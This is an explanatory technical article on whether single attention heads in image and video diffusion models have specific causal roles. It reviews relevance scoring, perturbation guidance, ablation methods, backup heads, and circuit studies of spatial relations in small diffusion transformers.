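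The number of heads that must be altered to remove a concept can be smaller than the number that produce it. Multiplying a head's weight by −2 makes the head subtract twice what it used to add. Suppose all 128 heads added one unit of "copper" each. If we set them to zero one at a time, some copper would remain until the last head. But multiplying by −2 lowers the total by three units per head, so the total would reach zero after 43 heads, even though all 128 contributed equally. Comparing the orders in which heads are altered is still fair, because every order uses the same factor.

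The test was inconclusive for lighting because Stable Diffusion XL often failed to distinguish prompts for natural light from prompts for a spotlight, so there was no reliable effect to remove. The model drew the right facial expressions, but the two orders made no meaningful difference. Park and colleagues suspect that their ten expression words were too broad. It is also possible that no small group of heads handles expressions.

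Researchers can also use the vectors to steer the model. Stable Diffusion 1.4 often draws the plant when "lavender" is meant as a colour. To correct this, the researchers multiplied each head's weights on the word by twice its colour score minus its plant score. Across ten prompts with ten seeds each, such corrections cut the share of images that human raters judged to be misread from 63.0 to 15.9 per cent. The researchers chose prompts that the model often misreads, so we shouldn't expect as large a gain on ordinary prompts.

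### Averaging only the relevant heads

If some heads are more relevant to animals than others, their maps might also show more clearly where an animal is. Park, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* by comparing their method with DAAM, a widely used method from 2022 that averages a word's maps over all heads and steps. Their method averages only the maps from the 30 heads with the highest HRV scores for animals.

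They generated 100 images of ten kinds of animal with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and used a segmentation model to mark the animal in each. They turned the averaged maps into regions by keeping every position above a threshold. The table gives the mean intersection over union between these regions and the marked animals, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Heads averaged | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.4 | Threshold 0.5 |
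| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 128 (DAAM) | 0.7490 | 0.7540 | 0.6261 |
| 20 most relevant | 0.7436 | 0.7001 | 0.5386 |
| 30 most relevant | 0.7698 | 0.7765 | 0.6785 |
| 40 most relevant | 0.7669 | 0.7412 | 0.6315 |
| 30 least relevant | 0.6654 | 0.6172 | 0.4649 |

At the best threshold, selecting heads raised the score from 0.7540 to 0.7765. This is weak evidence for selection, because the researchers chose the number of heads, 30, using the same animal benchmark. The 20 most relevant heads did worse than DAAM at every threshold, which is odd if more relevant heads give better maps. Perhaps 20 heads miss parts of the animal, since a single head may cover only part of it, as *Seg4Diff* reports for Stable Diffusion 3.

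The gap between the 30 most and 30 least relevant heads is much wider and supports a real association. But the least relevant heads still reached 0.6654 at the lowest threshold. Either they also contain considerable information about the animal's location, or the animals were large and central enough to make a fair overlap easy.

Given the prompt "A mouse and other office objects are on the desk", the model drew both an animal and a computer mouse. DAAM's map for "mouse" highlighted both. The map from the 30 heads most relevant to animals highlighted only the animal, and the map from the 30 most relevant to electronics highlighted only the device. Averaging over all heads can therefore hide that different heads link the same word to different objects. This is a single image, and we would need to test many ambiguous prompts to know how often maps from selected heads separate a word's meanings.

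### Exaggerating the effect of one head

Both of these studies used U-Nets. The main evidence for DiTs comes from Ahn and colleagues, who examined Stable Diffusion 3, which has 24 layers of 24 heads each, and FLUX.1-dev, which has 57 layers of 24 heads each. A later version of their paper is titled *Where and How to Perturb* (2025).

They replace one head's attention map with the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each token then attends only to itself, so the head no longer moves information between tokens. At each step, the network makes one prediction with the normal map and one with the replaced map. The sampler combines them:

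guided = (1 + w) × original − w × perturbed

This equals original + w × (original − perturbed), so the sampler moves away from the perturbed prediction, and w sets how far.

In Stable Diffusion 3, using L11H15 in this way shears the picture, slanting its contents from top left to bottom right. L1H10 changes the lighting, and other heads make the picture darker or bluer. Using L1H10 and L11H15 together produces both changes, and using several darkening heads together makes the picture darker still.

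The evidence for these labels is example images. Ahn and colleagues call the shearing consistent, but they don't report its angle or how often it occurs. With 576 heads to look through, chance matches are a concern here too. Comparing the slant of new images guided with L11H15 to that of images guided with other heads would test whether the effect is consistent or a chance match.

Unlike removing a head, this procedure amplifies the difference between the normal prediction and the altered one. Suppose the normal prediction leads to an image with a brightness of 50 out of 100, and replacing one head's map raises this to 52. We would probably not notice that change on its own. With w = 5, the default for these images, the guidance formula gives 50 + 5 × (50 − 52) = 40, which is visibly darker. The sampler repeats this push at each of 20 steps, starting each time from the already altered latent,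 so the image can end up unlike anything the model would normally produce.

A striking result therefore shows the direction of a head's influence, but not that the influence is large in ordinary generation. Ordinary pictures aren't slanted, so slanting is unlikely to be the normal function of L11H15, the shearing head. It may affect position or shape in a way that looks like a slant only when the effect is exaggerated.

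Replacing the attention map with the identity matrix doesn't remove the head either, because the head still adds each token's own value to the residual stream. In a joint-attention model, the replacement cuts each image patch off from both the prompt and the rest of the image within that head, so we can't tell whether L1H10 affects lighting through the words or through other patches.

Ahn and colleagues also introduce a milder version, SoftPAG, which blends the normal map A with the identity matrix I:

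A′ = (1 − u)A + uI

If a token's attention weight on itself is normally 0.1, setting u = 0.5 raises it to 0.55 and halves the token's other weights. Full replacement (u = 1) tended to oversaturate and simplify the pictures, and the best value of u was below 1 on most quality measures.

*PractiLight (2025)* looks for lighting heads in another way, in the self-attention layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a U-Net. The researchers trained a small set of extra weights for relighting images and measured how much these weights changed each head. They then inserted features from a target image into the most changed head of each layer, and compared the result with that from the least changed heads. They take the comparison as confirmation that the training had altered the right heads. But the ranking assumes that the heads that changed most are the most involved in lighting, and a head that already carried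 lighting information well might have needed little change.

### Searching for heads that improve an image

Ahn and colleagues' search method, HeadHunter, automates the choice of heads. In each round, it tries adding each remaining head to the selected set, generates images for several prompts and seeds, scores them, and keeps the heads with the best scores. To improve general image quality, the researchers scored images with PickScore, a model trained to predict which images people prefer. They ran one round with 20 prompt-seed pairs, which took 11,520 images (576 heads × 20 pairs), and kept 24 heads.

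On 1,000 new prompts, perturbing fewer than ten of these heads gave a better FID than perturbing all 24 heads of the best single layer. FID compares the statistics of generated and real images. The researchers had selected the heads with a different measure, PickScore, so the gain isn't specific to one measure. This is good evidence that heads in the same layer respond differently to perturbation. But a head can improve quality under guidance without being associated with any nameable concept.

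The search for styles addresses the question more directly. For each of 55 styles, such as "cinematic lighting, dramatic tone", the researchers ran five rounds on Stable Diffusion 3 and kept three heads per round. The selected heads also strengthened the style in images of new subjects. The tests on new subjects compared the results with unguided images and classifier-free guidance; a comparison with 15 random heads would show how much the choice of heads matters. About 25 per cent of the style heads were in layer 16 or later, compared with 3 per cent of the heads selected for general quality, so the two searches tended to select heads from different parts of the network.

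Some heads were useful only in combination. One produced blurry, reddish pictures on its own but gave the image a warm tone when added to heads that had already improved the structure. A search that tested each head only once would have rejected it for poor quality.

Ahn and colleagues also used their style heads with an empty prompt. Traces of some styles, including line art and cubism, still appeared, but others, such as a psychedelic style, became weak or ambiguous without the style words. The heads for those weaker styles may strengthen whatever style is named in the prompt instead of supplying one. The researchers suggest that heads may be polysemantic, meaning one head serves several functions.

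### Heads that respond to a risky word

Zhang and colleagues wanted to stop FLUX.1-dev from producing nudity, violence and imitations of artists' styles. They measured how strongly each head connects the image to a risky word. For head k and the word at position t, the sensitivity is

Sₖ(t) = average of Aₖ[i, t] over the 5 per cent of image positions i with the largest weights

At 512 × 512 pixels, this covers about 51 of the 1,024 image tokens. Averaging over the whole image would give low scores to heads that respond only where a small object appears.

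On 1,500 prompts about 100 kinds of ordinary object, the most sensitive 5 per cent of heads (about 68 of 1,368) accounted for 78.2 per cent of total sensitivity. *SACE (2026)* describes a similar concentration in an autoregressive image model, which predicts a picture in stages instead of removing noise. The average weight on a concept word was 0.045 over 1,120 heads, but some heads reached about 0.8. Sixty-three heads at 0.8 would produce that average if the rest put no weight on the word.

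Concentration alone doesn't show that heads specialise in particular concepts, because the same 68 heads might respond to every noun. For each word, Zhang and colleagues therefore recorded the sensitivities of all 1,368 heads as a vector. A classifier that gave each vector the label of its nearest neighbour identified the right object 98.73 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for guessing, so different words do produce different patterns across the heads.

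Those patterns may identify the word more than the visual concept. If the prompts for a class all use the same name, the classifier only has to recognise that name. Training it on "dog" and testing it on "puppy" would be a better test. High accuracy also doesn't require any head to be dedicated to one concept. Seven heads, each either high or low, can form 128 combinations, enough to give each of the 100 objects its own pattern, even though a typical head would be high for about half the objects.

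The researchers then set the weight on the word "nude" to zero in selected heads. In their example, doing this in the most sensitive 5 per cent of heads removed the nudity, while doing it in the least sensitive 99 per cent did not. This difference partly follows from how they chose the heads, because setting a weight to zero changes almost nothing if it is already close to zero. A fairer comparison would remove the same total weight from both groups.

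Zhang and colleagues used these measurements to build a safeguard. It compares each prompt token's vector with stored vectors for risky and safe concepts, then lowers the attention scores of tokens that look risky. On 100 sexual prompts, it cut the number of risky images to 45.9 per cent of the original, compared with 61.3 per cent for the best competing method. On Qwen-Image, it cut the number to 38.0 per cent.

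They also compared versions with and without an adjustment for each head's sensitivity. At the strongest setting they tried, 29.7 per cent of the risk remained with the adjustment and 56.8 per cent without it. Knowing which heads are sensitive seems to help, but the adjustment also increases total suppression, so we can't attribute the whole gain to choosing the right heads.

### One head with many labels

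These methods can give one head many labels, so an "animal head" may not deal mainly with animals. If we call 30 of Stable Diffusion 1.4's 128 heads relevant to each of 34 concepts, we assign 34 × 30 = 1,020 labels, an average of about eight per head. Some heads may have many more and others none.

HRV scoring also can't show that a concept has no corresponding heads. A concept that received a million points and one that received ten thousand both end up with vectors that add up to 128, and both have a "most relevant" head. The scores are useful for ranking heads within a concept, but not for judging which of two concepts has the stronger association.

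Choosing the concepts in advance is also a problem, because the scoring assigns each of a head's points to one of the 34 concepts, even if the head responds to reflections or to something we have no word for. Wan2.1 also uses cross-attention, so a researcher could run the scoring on head 7 of block 15. If the head does follow outlines, its points might go to "shape", or to whichever listed word best matched its queries. When Park and colleagues added tableware as a 35th concept, the other vectors barely changed. This shows that the scores are stable, but the list could still leave out things the heads respond to.

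To test whether a group of heads is specific to a concept, we could weaken those heads and measure the effect on all the other concepts as well. Park and colleagues give two small examples of this in Stable Diffusion XL. For the prompt "a plastic car melting", weakening the heads most relevant to physical and chemical processes removed the melting first and left the car. Weakening the heads most relevant to vehicles removed the car first, and the melting lasted longer. A prompt about a rusting metal chair gave a similar separation between the rust and the metal. In the car example, though, weakening the "melting" heads also affected the plastic early on, so the separation wasn't complete.

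## How is a head ablated, and what does the result measure?

Park and colleagues multiplied a head's weights on the prompt by −2, Ahn and colleagues replaced its attention map with the identity matrix, and Zhang and colleagues set its weight on one word to zero. None of these interventions removes the whole head, so to judge whether a head has a causal role, we need to know what each one removes and what it leaves in place.

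Head h adds OₕWₕ to the residual stream. An ablation replaces the head's output Oₕ with another, runs the later layers on the altered stream, and compares the result with the result of a run without the ablation.

| Intervention | New output of the head | What the comparison measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zeroing | 0 | The effect of everything the head adds |
| Mean replacement | The average of Oₕ over a reference set | The effect of the part that varies within that set |
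| Scaling | gOₕ | How the result changes as the head gets weaker (g < 1), stronger (g > 1) or reversed (g < 0) |
| Blocking | A′V, where A′ gives the chosen tokens no weight | The effect of what the head takes from those tokens |
| Patching | Oₕ from a run on another prompt | How much of the difference between the prompts passes through the head |

Blocking tokens usually means setting their scores to −∞ before the softmax, which then divides their weight among the remaining tokens. If a head gives "cat" a weight of 0.6 at some position, blocking "cat" multiplies every other weight there by 1/0.4 = 2.5, so the head also adds more from every other token. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, avoided this problem in models that answer questions about pictures. They replaced the keys and values of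 the image tokens with averages from 100 other images, so each head still had typical keys and values to attend to.

Patching can test whether a head carries a specific difference between two prompts. For example, we could generate a cat and a dog from the same noise and insert one head's output from the dog run into the cat run. If the animal becomes more doglike, the head carries some of what distinguishes the prompts. *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (Zaleska, Popek and colleagues, 2026) argues that swapping prompts can miss choices that the prompt leaves open, such as the colour in "a photo of flowers". Prompts rarely mention outlines, so this kind of patching is a poor test of head 7. Patching from an unrelated prompt, called resample ablation, is an alternative to zeroing that keeps the head's output realistic.

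### Why zero is an unusual value

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, point out that zero is an arbitrary replacement for a head's output. Later layers may rely on the head's average output as a constant, which zeroing also removes. In the language model GPT-2 small, they found that zeroing gave noisy results, so they replaced outputs with averages instead.

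Whether a head appears to matter can depend on whether its output is replaced with zero or with its average. Suppose a head's constant output cancels a faint grid. Zeroing the output makes the grid appear, but replacing it with the average changes nothing, because the output is already the average. Both results are correct, because the network needs the constant but the head adds nothing that depends on the picture.

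Zeroing a head's output also changes the scale of the residual stream. Before later layers use a token's vector, the transformer divides it by a number that grows with the vector's length. If the head's output points in the same direction as the rest of the vector, removing it makes that number smaller, so whatever remains is larger after the division than it would have been with the head intact.

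*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measured how ablating one head of the small language model Pythia-160M changed the normalisation divisor, using the 2 per cent of tokens where the head most strongly supported the correct next word. The divisor shrank on all of these tokens after zeroing, on 98.75 per cent after mean replacement and on 90.66 per cent after resampling. Zeroing another head in that model sometimes raised the score of the correct word, even though the head had been supporting it. DiTs also normalise their tokens, so stronger contrast after zeroing a head could come from a smaller divisor enlarging the remaining signal, and not from the loss of what the head normally adds.

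### Choosing the step, the guidance pass and the seed

Generating the cat clip takes 25 steps with two guidance passes each, so head 7 can be removed in any of 50 passes. Removing it at every step lets the changes build up. Alternatively, a researcher can give the same partly denoised latent to the intact and altered networks and compare their predictions. This isolates the effect at one step, but that effect may not be visible in the finished clip.

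The choice of guidance pass affects the size of the result. If c is the prediction with the prompt, u the prediction without it, and s the guidance scale, the sampler uses

guided = u + s(c − u)

If an ablation shifts the prediction with the prompt, c, by δ₁ and the prediction without it, u, by δ₂, the guided prediction shifts by sδ₁ + (1 − s)δ₂. With s = 5 and the same shift δ in both passes, the guided prediction shifts by 5δ − 4δ = δ. If the head is removed only from the pass with the prompt, it shifts by 5δ. We therefore can't compare two ablation results without knowing which passes the researchers changed.

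The intact and altered runs must also start from the same random noise, so that any difference between the clips comes from the ablation. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) note in *The Hydra Effect* that a causal analysis of a diffusion model can treat noise as an outside variable.

### How many heads a language model can lose

The standard methods come from language models. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) studied an English-to-French translation model, removing one head at a time by multiplying its output by 0. The full model had a BLEU score of 36.05 (BLEU measures overlap with human translations on a scale of 0 to 100). Of the 96 self-attention heads that process the English sentence, only 8 changed the score significantly when removed, and 4 of those removals improved it.

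Michel and colleagues could remove only about 20 per cent of the heads across the whole translation model, or 40 per cent of the heads in BERT, before performance noticeably suffered. Beyond that point it dropped sharply. If most heads did nothing, most of them could have been removed together. A head that the model can lose on its own may therefore still be needed when other heads are removed too.

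The heads that carry information from the English sentence to the French one were the most sensitive to pruning. They are the closest counterpart to Wan's cross-attention heads. Removing all but the best head in the last layer of these heads lowered the BLEU score by 13.56 points.

*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* reports much heavier pruning. In English-to-Russian translation, the researchers removed 38 of the encoder's 48 heads and lost only 0.15 BLEU. On film subtitles, they removed all but 4 and lost 0.25. But they kept training the encoder while a penalty pushed the heads' scaling factors towards zero, so the remaining heads could adapt. Some heads that had attended to neighbouring words began to track grammatical relations as well. The experiment therefore measures how many heads the encoder needs after it has adapted, not what the removed heads did in the original model.

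A model can have both specialised heads and spare ones. The simplified model of attention in *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) needed roughly one head for each hidden feature of the data, and the rest could be removed. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) argues that dividing attention among heads reduces interference between the relations a model has to represent. This account predicts both specialised heads and heads that can be removed safely.

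### Heads that compensate for a missing one

Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small continues with "Mary". Wang and colleagues traced most of this behaviour to 26 heads, including three "name movers" that copy the right name to the output. When they replaced the name movers' outputs with averages, the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads now did the copying. They identified eight of these backup heads, four of which already closely resembled name movers before the intervention.

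Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation in a language model with 7 billion parameters that had trained without dropout, though they removed whole attention layers rather than single heads. When they removed a middle layer, later parts of the network restored about 70 per cent of the lost support for the predicted word. Sometimes a later attention layer contributed more, which they call the Hydra effect. Later feed-forward layers, which normally cancel part of what attention adds, also compensated by cancelling less.

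Ablating a head removes part of the residual stream. Later layers compute their outputs from that stream, so their outputs change even though the model has learned nothing new.

An ablation measures a head's total effect, which is the change in the result after all later layers have responded. The direct effect is the change we would see if the later layers kept their original outputs. Rushing and Nanda define self-repair as the difference:

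self-repair = change in the score − change in the direct effect

Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct word, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2. The difference, 0.3, is called self-repair. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair when they removed single heads on ordinary text. It was usually incomplete and varied widely between words, and it sometimes exceeded the head's original effect. They estimate that changes in normalisation may account for about 30 per cent of it.

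A researcher could make the same measurement in a DiT by removing a head and comparing two predictions for one step, one with the later blocks' outputs frozen and one with those blocks free to respond. A DiT might also recover from the removal between steps, because the other heads work on the altered latent at the next step.

### Two heads that cover for each other

We can measure how two heads depend on each other by removing them separately and together. If D is the damage to some score, then

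interaction = D(both) − D(first) − D(second)

In a hypothetical example, head 7 of block 15 sharpens the cat's outline, and head 4 of block 18 does so only where the outline is missing. The table gives invented sharpness scores.

| Heads removed | Sharpness | Damage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 80 | 0 |
| Block 15, head 7 | 78 | 2 |
| Block 18, head 4 | 80 | 0 |
| Both | 50 | 30 |

The interaction is 30 − 2 − 0 = 28. Someone who tested the heads only one at a time would conclude that both were nearly useless.

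An interaction of zero suggests that the heads contribute independently. If head 4 needed head 7's output to work, removing either head, or both, would lower the score by 30, giving an interaction of −30. But two unrelated heads could give the same result if the score can't fall below 50, so the researcher should check that the score can still fall further.

Two heads in the same block read the same input in parallel, so ablating one can't change the other's output within the same pass. The remaining head can still make up for the loss if both add the same information and one copy is enough for later layers. Finding such pairs is laborious because Wan's 360 cross-attention heads form 64,620 possible pairs.

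Wang and colleagues describe a similar problem with whole circuits. If a model has two identical circuits and either is enough to produce the behaviour, a researcher who finds one may not look for the other. They therefore removed the same groups of heads from their 26-head circuit and from the full model, and compared the scores. The scores were similar for most groups they tried, but a targeted search found groups for which they differed by up to 3.09. The intact model scored 3.56 on the same measure.

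### Removing many heads at once

Kim and colleagues asked vision-language models to name the main object in a photograph and blocked the flow of image information through one head at a time. In 80 per cent of cases with LLaVA-1.5-7B, no single head accounted for more than 5 per cent of the score for the right answer.

They then blocked a random 75 per cent of the heads and recorded the score, repeating this 10,000 times for each image with a new random set each time. A linear regression estimated how much each head's presence raised the score. On runs not used to fit it, the regression explained on average more than 77 per cent of the variation in the score in each of the ten models. Restoring heads in the order of these estimates recovered 80 per cent of the original score with fewer heads than restoring them in the order given by single-head ablation or by attention weight.

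This method finds more because it can detect heads that back each other up. Suppose the score drops by 30 only if both heads in a pair are missing. Removing one head from the intact model then leaves the score unchanged. If 75 per cent of heads are missing at random, the other head is absent 75 per cent of the time, so having the first raises the score by 0.75 × 30 = 22.5 on average. However, this estimate describes the head's effect in a heavily damaged model, not in normal use.

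Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, looked for sets of heads by scaling the heads instead. They gave every head in four Llama 3 language models a factor between 0 and 1, then tuned all the factors together to improve the model's answers, without changing its weights. They did this once with slight pressure towards 1 and once towards 0. A head helps with the task if its factor ends near 1 both times, interferes if it ends near 0 both times, and is irrelevant if it ends near whichever value it was pushed towards.

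Nam and colleagues repeated the tuning from ten random seeds. Across all tasks, 84 per cent of heads counted as helpful or interfering at least once. But on grammar tasks, at most 1.5 per cent of any model's heads were helpful in all ten runs, compared with 18 to 38 per cent on mathematics. Apparently, several different sets of heads could handle the grammar tasks, so whether a head mattered depended on which others were active.

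### A test for Wan's head 7

Cole and Grierson's observation is about where head 7 attends, so the main intervention should remove the spatial pattern of the head's output but keep the total in each frame. We can do this by replacing the output at every position with its average over all positions in the same latent frame, which spreads the same total evenly over the cat and the background. We apply this at all 25 steps and in both guidance passes, then repeat the test by setting the output to zero instead, to see whether the result depends on the type of ablation.

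We generate 60 clips per condition, using three seeds for each of 20 new prompts describing different animals. Every altered clip starts from the same noise as its intact counterpart. We average the results over the three seeds for each prompt before comparing prompts.

The comparison heads should come from the 72 cross-attention heads in blocks 13 to 18, the most sensitive group in Cole and Grierson's *AttentionBender* experiments. If all 72 were interchangeable, head 7 would have a 1 in 72 chance (1.4 per cent) of having the largest effect. With only the 12 heads of block 15, the chance would be 8.3 per cent, which is too high to be convincing. Testing each of the 72 heads and the intact model, with 60 clips each, takes 4,380 clips.

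Some heads make larger contributions than others, so random heads are not enough as a comparison. With O′ for the replacement output, the size of the disturbance is

‖(O′ − O)W‖

averaged over positions and steps. We can compare head 7 with the ten heads whose disturbances are closest in size. If they blur the outline just as much, the damage doesn't point to a special role for head 7.

Four scores are needed to tell a loss of outlines from other kinds of damage:

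- Boundary sharpness is the average change in brightness across the animal's edge, divided by the average change at other edges in the frame. The division keeps general blur from counting as a lost outline.
- Object identity is how confidently an image classifier recognises the animal named in the prompt.
- Layout is the overlap between the animal's region in the altered clip and in the intact clip from the same seed.
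- Overall quality is a rating of the video that doesn't depend on the prompt.

A single score can miss damage. Zaleska and colleagues compared methods for reducing bias in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and report that one earlier method lowered a gender-bias score from 0.564 to 0.408 but raised FID from 120 to 166 (lower is better for both). For video, we should also report the amount of motion, because a fast-moving animal has blurrier edges.

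We can compare the four scores by measuring how many standard deviations each drop is from the average drop for the comparison heads. If removing head 7 lowers sharpness by 9 points, and removing a comparison head lowers it by 3 points on average with a standard deviation of 2, head 7's drop is (9 − 3)/2 = 3 standard deviations above average.

### What the results would allow us to say

| Result of removing head 7 | Conclusion |
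| --- | --- |
| Sharpness drops more than for comparison heads, and the other scores do not | Head 7 helps to produce outlines in this model on prompts like these |
| All four scores drop more than for comparison heads | Head 7 matters, but not specifically for outlines |
| Sharpness drops as much as it does for heads with equally large disturbances | There is no evidence of a special role |
| Layout or identity changes, but sharpness does not | Head 7 affects something other than what its map suggests |
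| Sharpness rises | Head 7 normally softens outlines, or later layers overcompensate for its absence |
| No score changes measurably | The test doesn't settle whether head 7 contributes to outlines |

Even the first result would support only the claim that the spatial pattern of head 7's output contributes to sharp boundaries. It wouldn't show that head 7 produces outlines by itself, or that it does nothing else.

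A null result could mean that a backup head made up for the loss, that the sharpness score did not capture the change, or that there were too few clips. Ha and colleagues' null result for temporal heads could have similar explanations. We can calculate how large an effect the test would have detected. If the change in sharpness has a standard deviation of 6 points across the 20 prompts, the standard error is 6/√20 = 1.3 points, and a 95 per cent confidence interval extends about 2.8 points either side of the average change. An average change of zero would be hard to reconcile with a true drop of 5 points, but not with a drop of 2.

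To look for backups, we could remove random halves of the 72 heads and use a regression to estimate each head's contribution to sharpness, as Kim and colleagues did for answers about photographs. Generating thousands of full clips for every prompt would take a lot of compute. Running single steps from saved latents, decoding the model's estimate of the finished clip and measuring its sharpness would take less. If head 7's estimated contribution were still close to zero, a hidden role in drawing outlines would be less plausible, although this search would miss a backup outside the six blocks.

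## Which single-head claims have ablations confirmed?

The clearest evidence that single heads in a DiT have specific causal roles comes from small models that draw only coloured shapes. *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (Wang et al., 2026) trained such models from scratch, looked for the heads that take position and shape from the prompt, and then removed them.

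### Two shapes on a grey background

The training set contains 10,000 images of 128 × 128 pixels. Each shows two different shapes (circle, square or triangle), one red and one blue. Most captions, such as "red square is above blue circle", give one of eight directions, four straight and four diagonal. The captions vary in wording ("above", "higher than"), and each colour word is left out half the time.

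The models follow the PixArt design, so the prompt can reach the image only through cross-attention. An image has 64 tokens (8 × 8), and a prompt has 20. The largest model has 144 cross-attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers, and the smaller models discussed here have 36, 18 and 9. A simple program checks each generated image by finding the coloured regions, counting their corners and comparing the positions of their centres.

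In the first set of models, each word has a fixed random vector plus a signal for its place in the prompt. The vectors contain no information about neighbouring words, so a head can get the direction only from the relation word itself. Without the position signal, the model can't distinguish a red square above a blue circle from a blue circle above a red square. The model got the relation right in 84 per cent of images with the signal and 21 per cent without it.

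### From ten million maps to one table

Even this small model produces far too many maps to look through. Generating 49 images for each of 96 prompts, with 14 steps per image and 144 heads, gives 96 × 49 × 14 × 144, or about 9.5 million, maps for just one of the two guidance passes. Averaging the maps over images would blur them, because the square is in a different place in each image.

Wang and colleagues instead sort the tokens before averaging, a method they call attention synopsis. A program finds the objects in each finished image and marks the image tokens they cover. It also marks the text tokens of a chosen kind, such as relation words. For each map A, it then computes

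S = Σ A[i, j] m(i) w(j)

The sum runs over all image tokens i and text tokens j, where m(i) measures how much token i belongs to the object, and w(j) is 1 for the chosen words and 0 for the others. S therefore measures how much weight the object's tokens place on those words. Because m follows the object wherever it appears, averaging over images preserves the link between object and word. Averaging over steps as well gives one number per head, in a table of 12 layers by 12 heads.

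The synopsis can show only the links that the researchers define. A head that traced outlines would have no column of its own unless someone added a mask for edges. The method also needs reliable object masks, which are easy to make for a red square on grey but harder for an ordinary photograph.

### A head for direction and a head for shape

One head, L2H8 (counting layers and heads from zero), dominates in the table for the first object and the relation words. For the second object, a few heads share this role.

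L2H8 depends on position. Every image token carries a fixed signal for its place in the grid. If p is that signal and r is the relation word's vector after a learned projection, the head's score is roughly

(W_Q p) · (W_K r)

where W_Q and W_K are the head's query and key matrices. The researchers computed this product for the whole grid. For "above", the scores are highest at the top and fall smoothly towards the bottom, and other relation words give slopes in other directions. The map for "below and right" is close to the sum of the maps for "below" and "right". The head can therefore respond at the very first step, when the latent is pure noise and there is no object to find.

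When the prompt contains the word "above", image tokens near the top take more of that word's value vector. This addition to the residual stream marks where the first object should go.

L4H3 uses the tag two layers later. It links each object's tokens to that object's shape word, whichever object the prompt mentions first and whatever the relation. It is most active at steps 4 to 8, after the relation head has marked the grid. Tokens with the first object's tag attend to the first shape word, whose values supply the features of a square or circle at those tokens' positions.

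### Removing the two heads

Wang and colleagues confirmed by ablation that heads L2H8 and L4H3 have causal roles. Removing only what L2H8 takes from the relation words lowered relation accuracy from 67 to 33 per cent. Removing what L4H3 takes from the object words lowered shape accuracy from 90 to 76 per cent. Doing the same to other heads had little effect in either case.

L2H8 is much closer to indispensable. The main relation score is lenient, because "above" counts as correct if the first object is more than 8 pixels higher than the second, however far it is to one side. Random placement, as in the training images, would satisfy this rule about 42 per cent of the time for the straight relations and 18 per cent for the diagonals, or 30 per cent overall. If the ablation used the same rule, the score of 33 per cent without L2H8 means the model had lost nearly all control over the layout.

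The model still scored 76 per cent without L4H3's link to the object words, whereas drawing two different shapes at random gives the right pair one time in three. Most of the information about shape must therefore reach the image in other ways. Other heads may normally carry some of it, or they may compensate when L4H3 is missing.

The researchers also tested whether L4H3 depends on L2H8. They took the position signals alone, added the output that L2H8 would write for a relation, and fed the result to L4H3 as if it were the image. The tagged positions attended selectively to the word "square". Without the added output, L4H3 showed only a weak pattern. This result supports the proposed order of the two heads, but the test examined L4H3's attention outside normal generation. A further test would insert the tag for the opposite direction while the model generates an image and check whether the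 objects swap places.

Relation heads also appeared in the models with 36 and 18 heads, but not in the one with 9. That model got the relation right in only 9 per cent of images, but it also drew both required shapes in only 36 per cent, so we can't attribute its failure to the missing relation head alone.

### The same task with a different text encoder

When Wang and colleagues replaced the random vectors with T5, a pretrained language model, the synopsis no longer showed a clear relation head. The diffusion transformer still performed the task about as well, with a relation accuracy of 81 per cent.

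The difference comes from what T5 does before the DiT receives the prompt. Its own attention layers mix the words, so the vector for "circle" in "red square is above blue circle" also contains information about "above". The researchers blocked attention to one word at a time. Blocking the relation word had little effect, while blocking the first shape word lowered relation accuracy by 15 per cent. Blocking the second shape word lowered shape, binding and relation accuracy by 50 per cent. (Binding means giving each shape its right colour.)

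They then changed the second shape word's vector directly. They estimated a direction for each spatial relation by comparing this word's vectors across prompts. For "blue circle is to the lower left of red square", they subtracted the "lower left" direction from the vector for "square" and added three times the "lower right" direction. The objects moved to match the new relation and kept their shapes and colours. This is strong evidence that the DiT takes the layout from the second shape word.

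The researchers searched the weights for the head responsible, without generating any images. For each head, they combined the relation directions with the position signals, as in the formula for L2H8, and compared the resulting grid with an ideal slope for each relation. L3H7 was one of the best matches. The evidence for it is weaker than for L2H8 because the causal tests with T5 changed words and vectors rather than the head itself. The researchers write that heads found by this search need ablation to confirm that they matter.

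That ablation was run on a 36-head model with another text encoder, CLIP. The search found two heads, L0H2 and L0H5, whose slopes point in opposite directions. Removing either head damaged the layout, and removing both lowered relation accuracy towards chance. Shape, colour and binding also got somewhat worse, so the effect was less specific than with random vectors.

The T5 model is also much easier to disrupt. The table gives the 144-head models' relation accuracy, in per cent, when the prompt's wording changes slightly.

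| Form of the prompt | Random vectors | T5 | CLIP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| red square is above blue circle | 84 | 81 | 76 |
| red square is above the blue circle | 86 | 50 | 78 |
| the red square is above the blue circle | 83 | 53 | 79 |
| red square above the blue circle | 84 | 40 | 77 |

Adding "the" changes T5's vector for the second shape word, partly along the directions that represent relations. The DiT uses this change as layout information and tends to put the first object too far to the lower left. The average cosine similarity between L3H7's slopes and the ideal slopes also changes, from −0.98 to 0.45. At −0.98 the slopes are almost exactly reversed, which gives later layers as much information as a perfect match.

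Even with the same DiT design and task, the text encoder determines which words a head must attend to. It also affects what a heatmap for one word means. In the T5 model, a head's map for "circle" can partly show its response to "above". Wan's text encoder also mixes the words of the prompt, so head 7's "cat" map may reflect other words in the prompt too.

### The step to a pretrained model

Wang and colleagues also tried their methods on PixArt-Sigma, a pretrained model that generates ordinary pictures, but it was bad at the task. They tested 30 pairs of objects with several random seeds and accounted for the model's biases, such as putting one object on the left regardless of the prompt. Only 8 of the 30 pairs showed more than trivial accuracy for both the objects and their relation.

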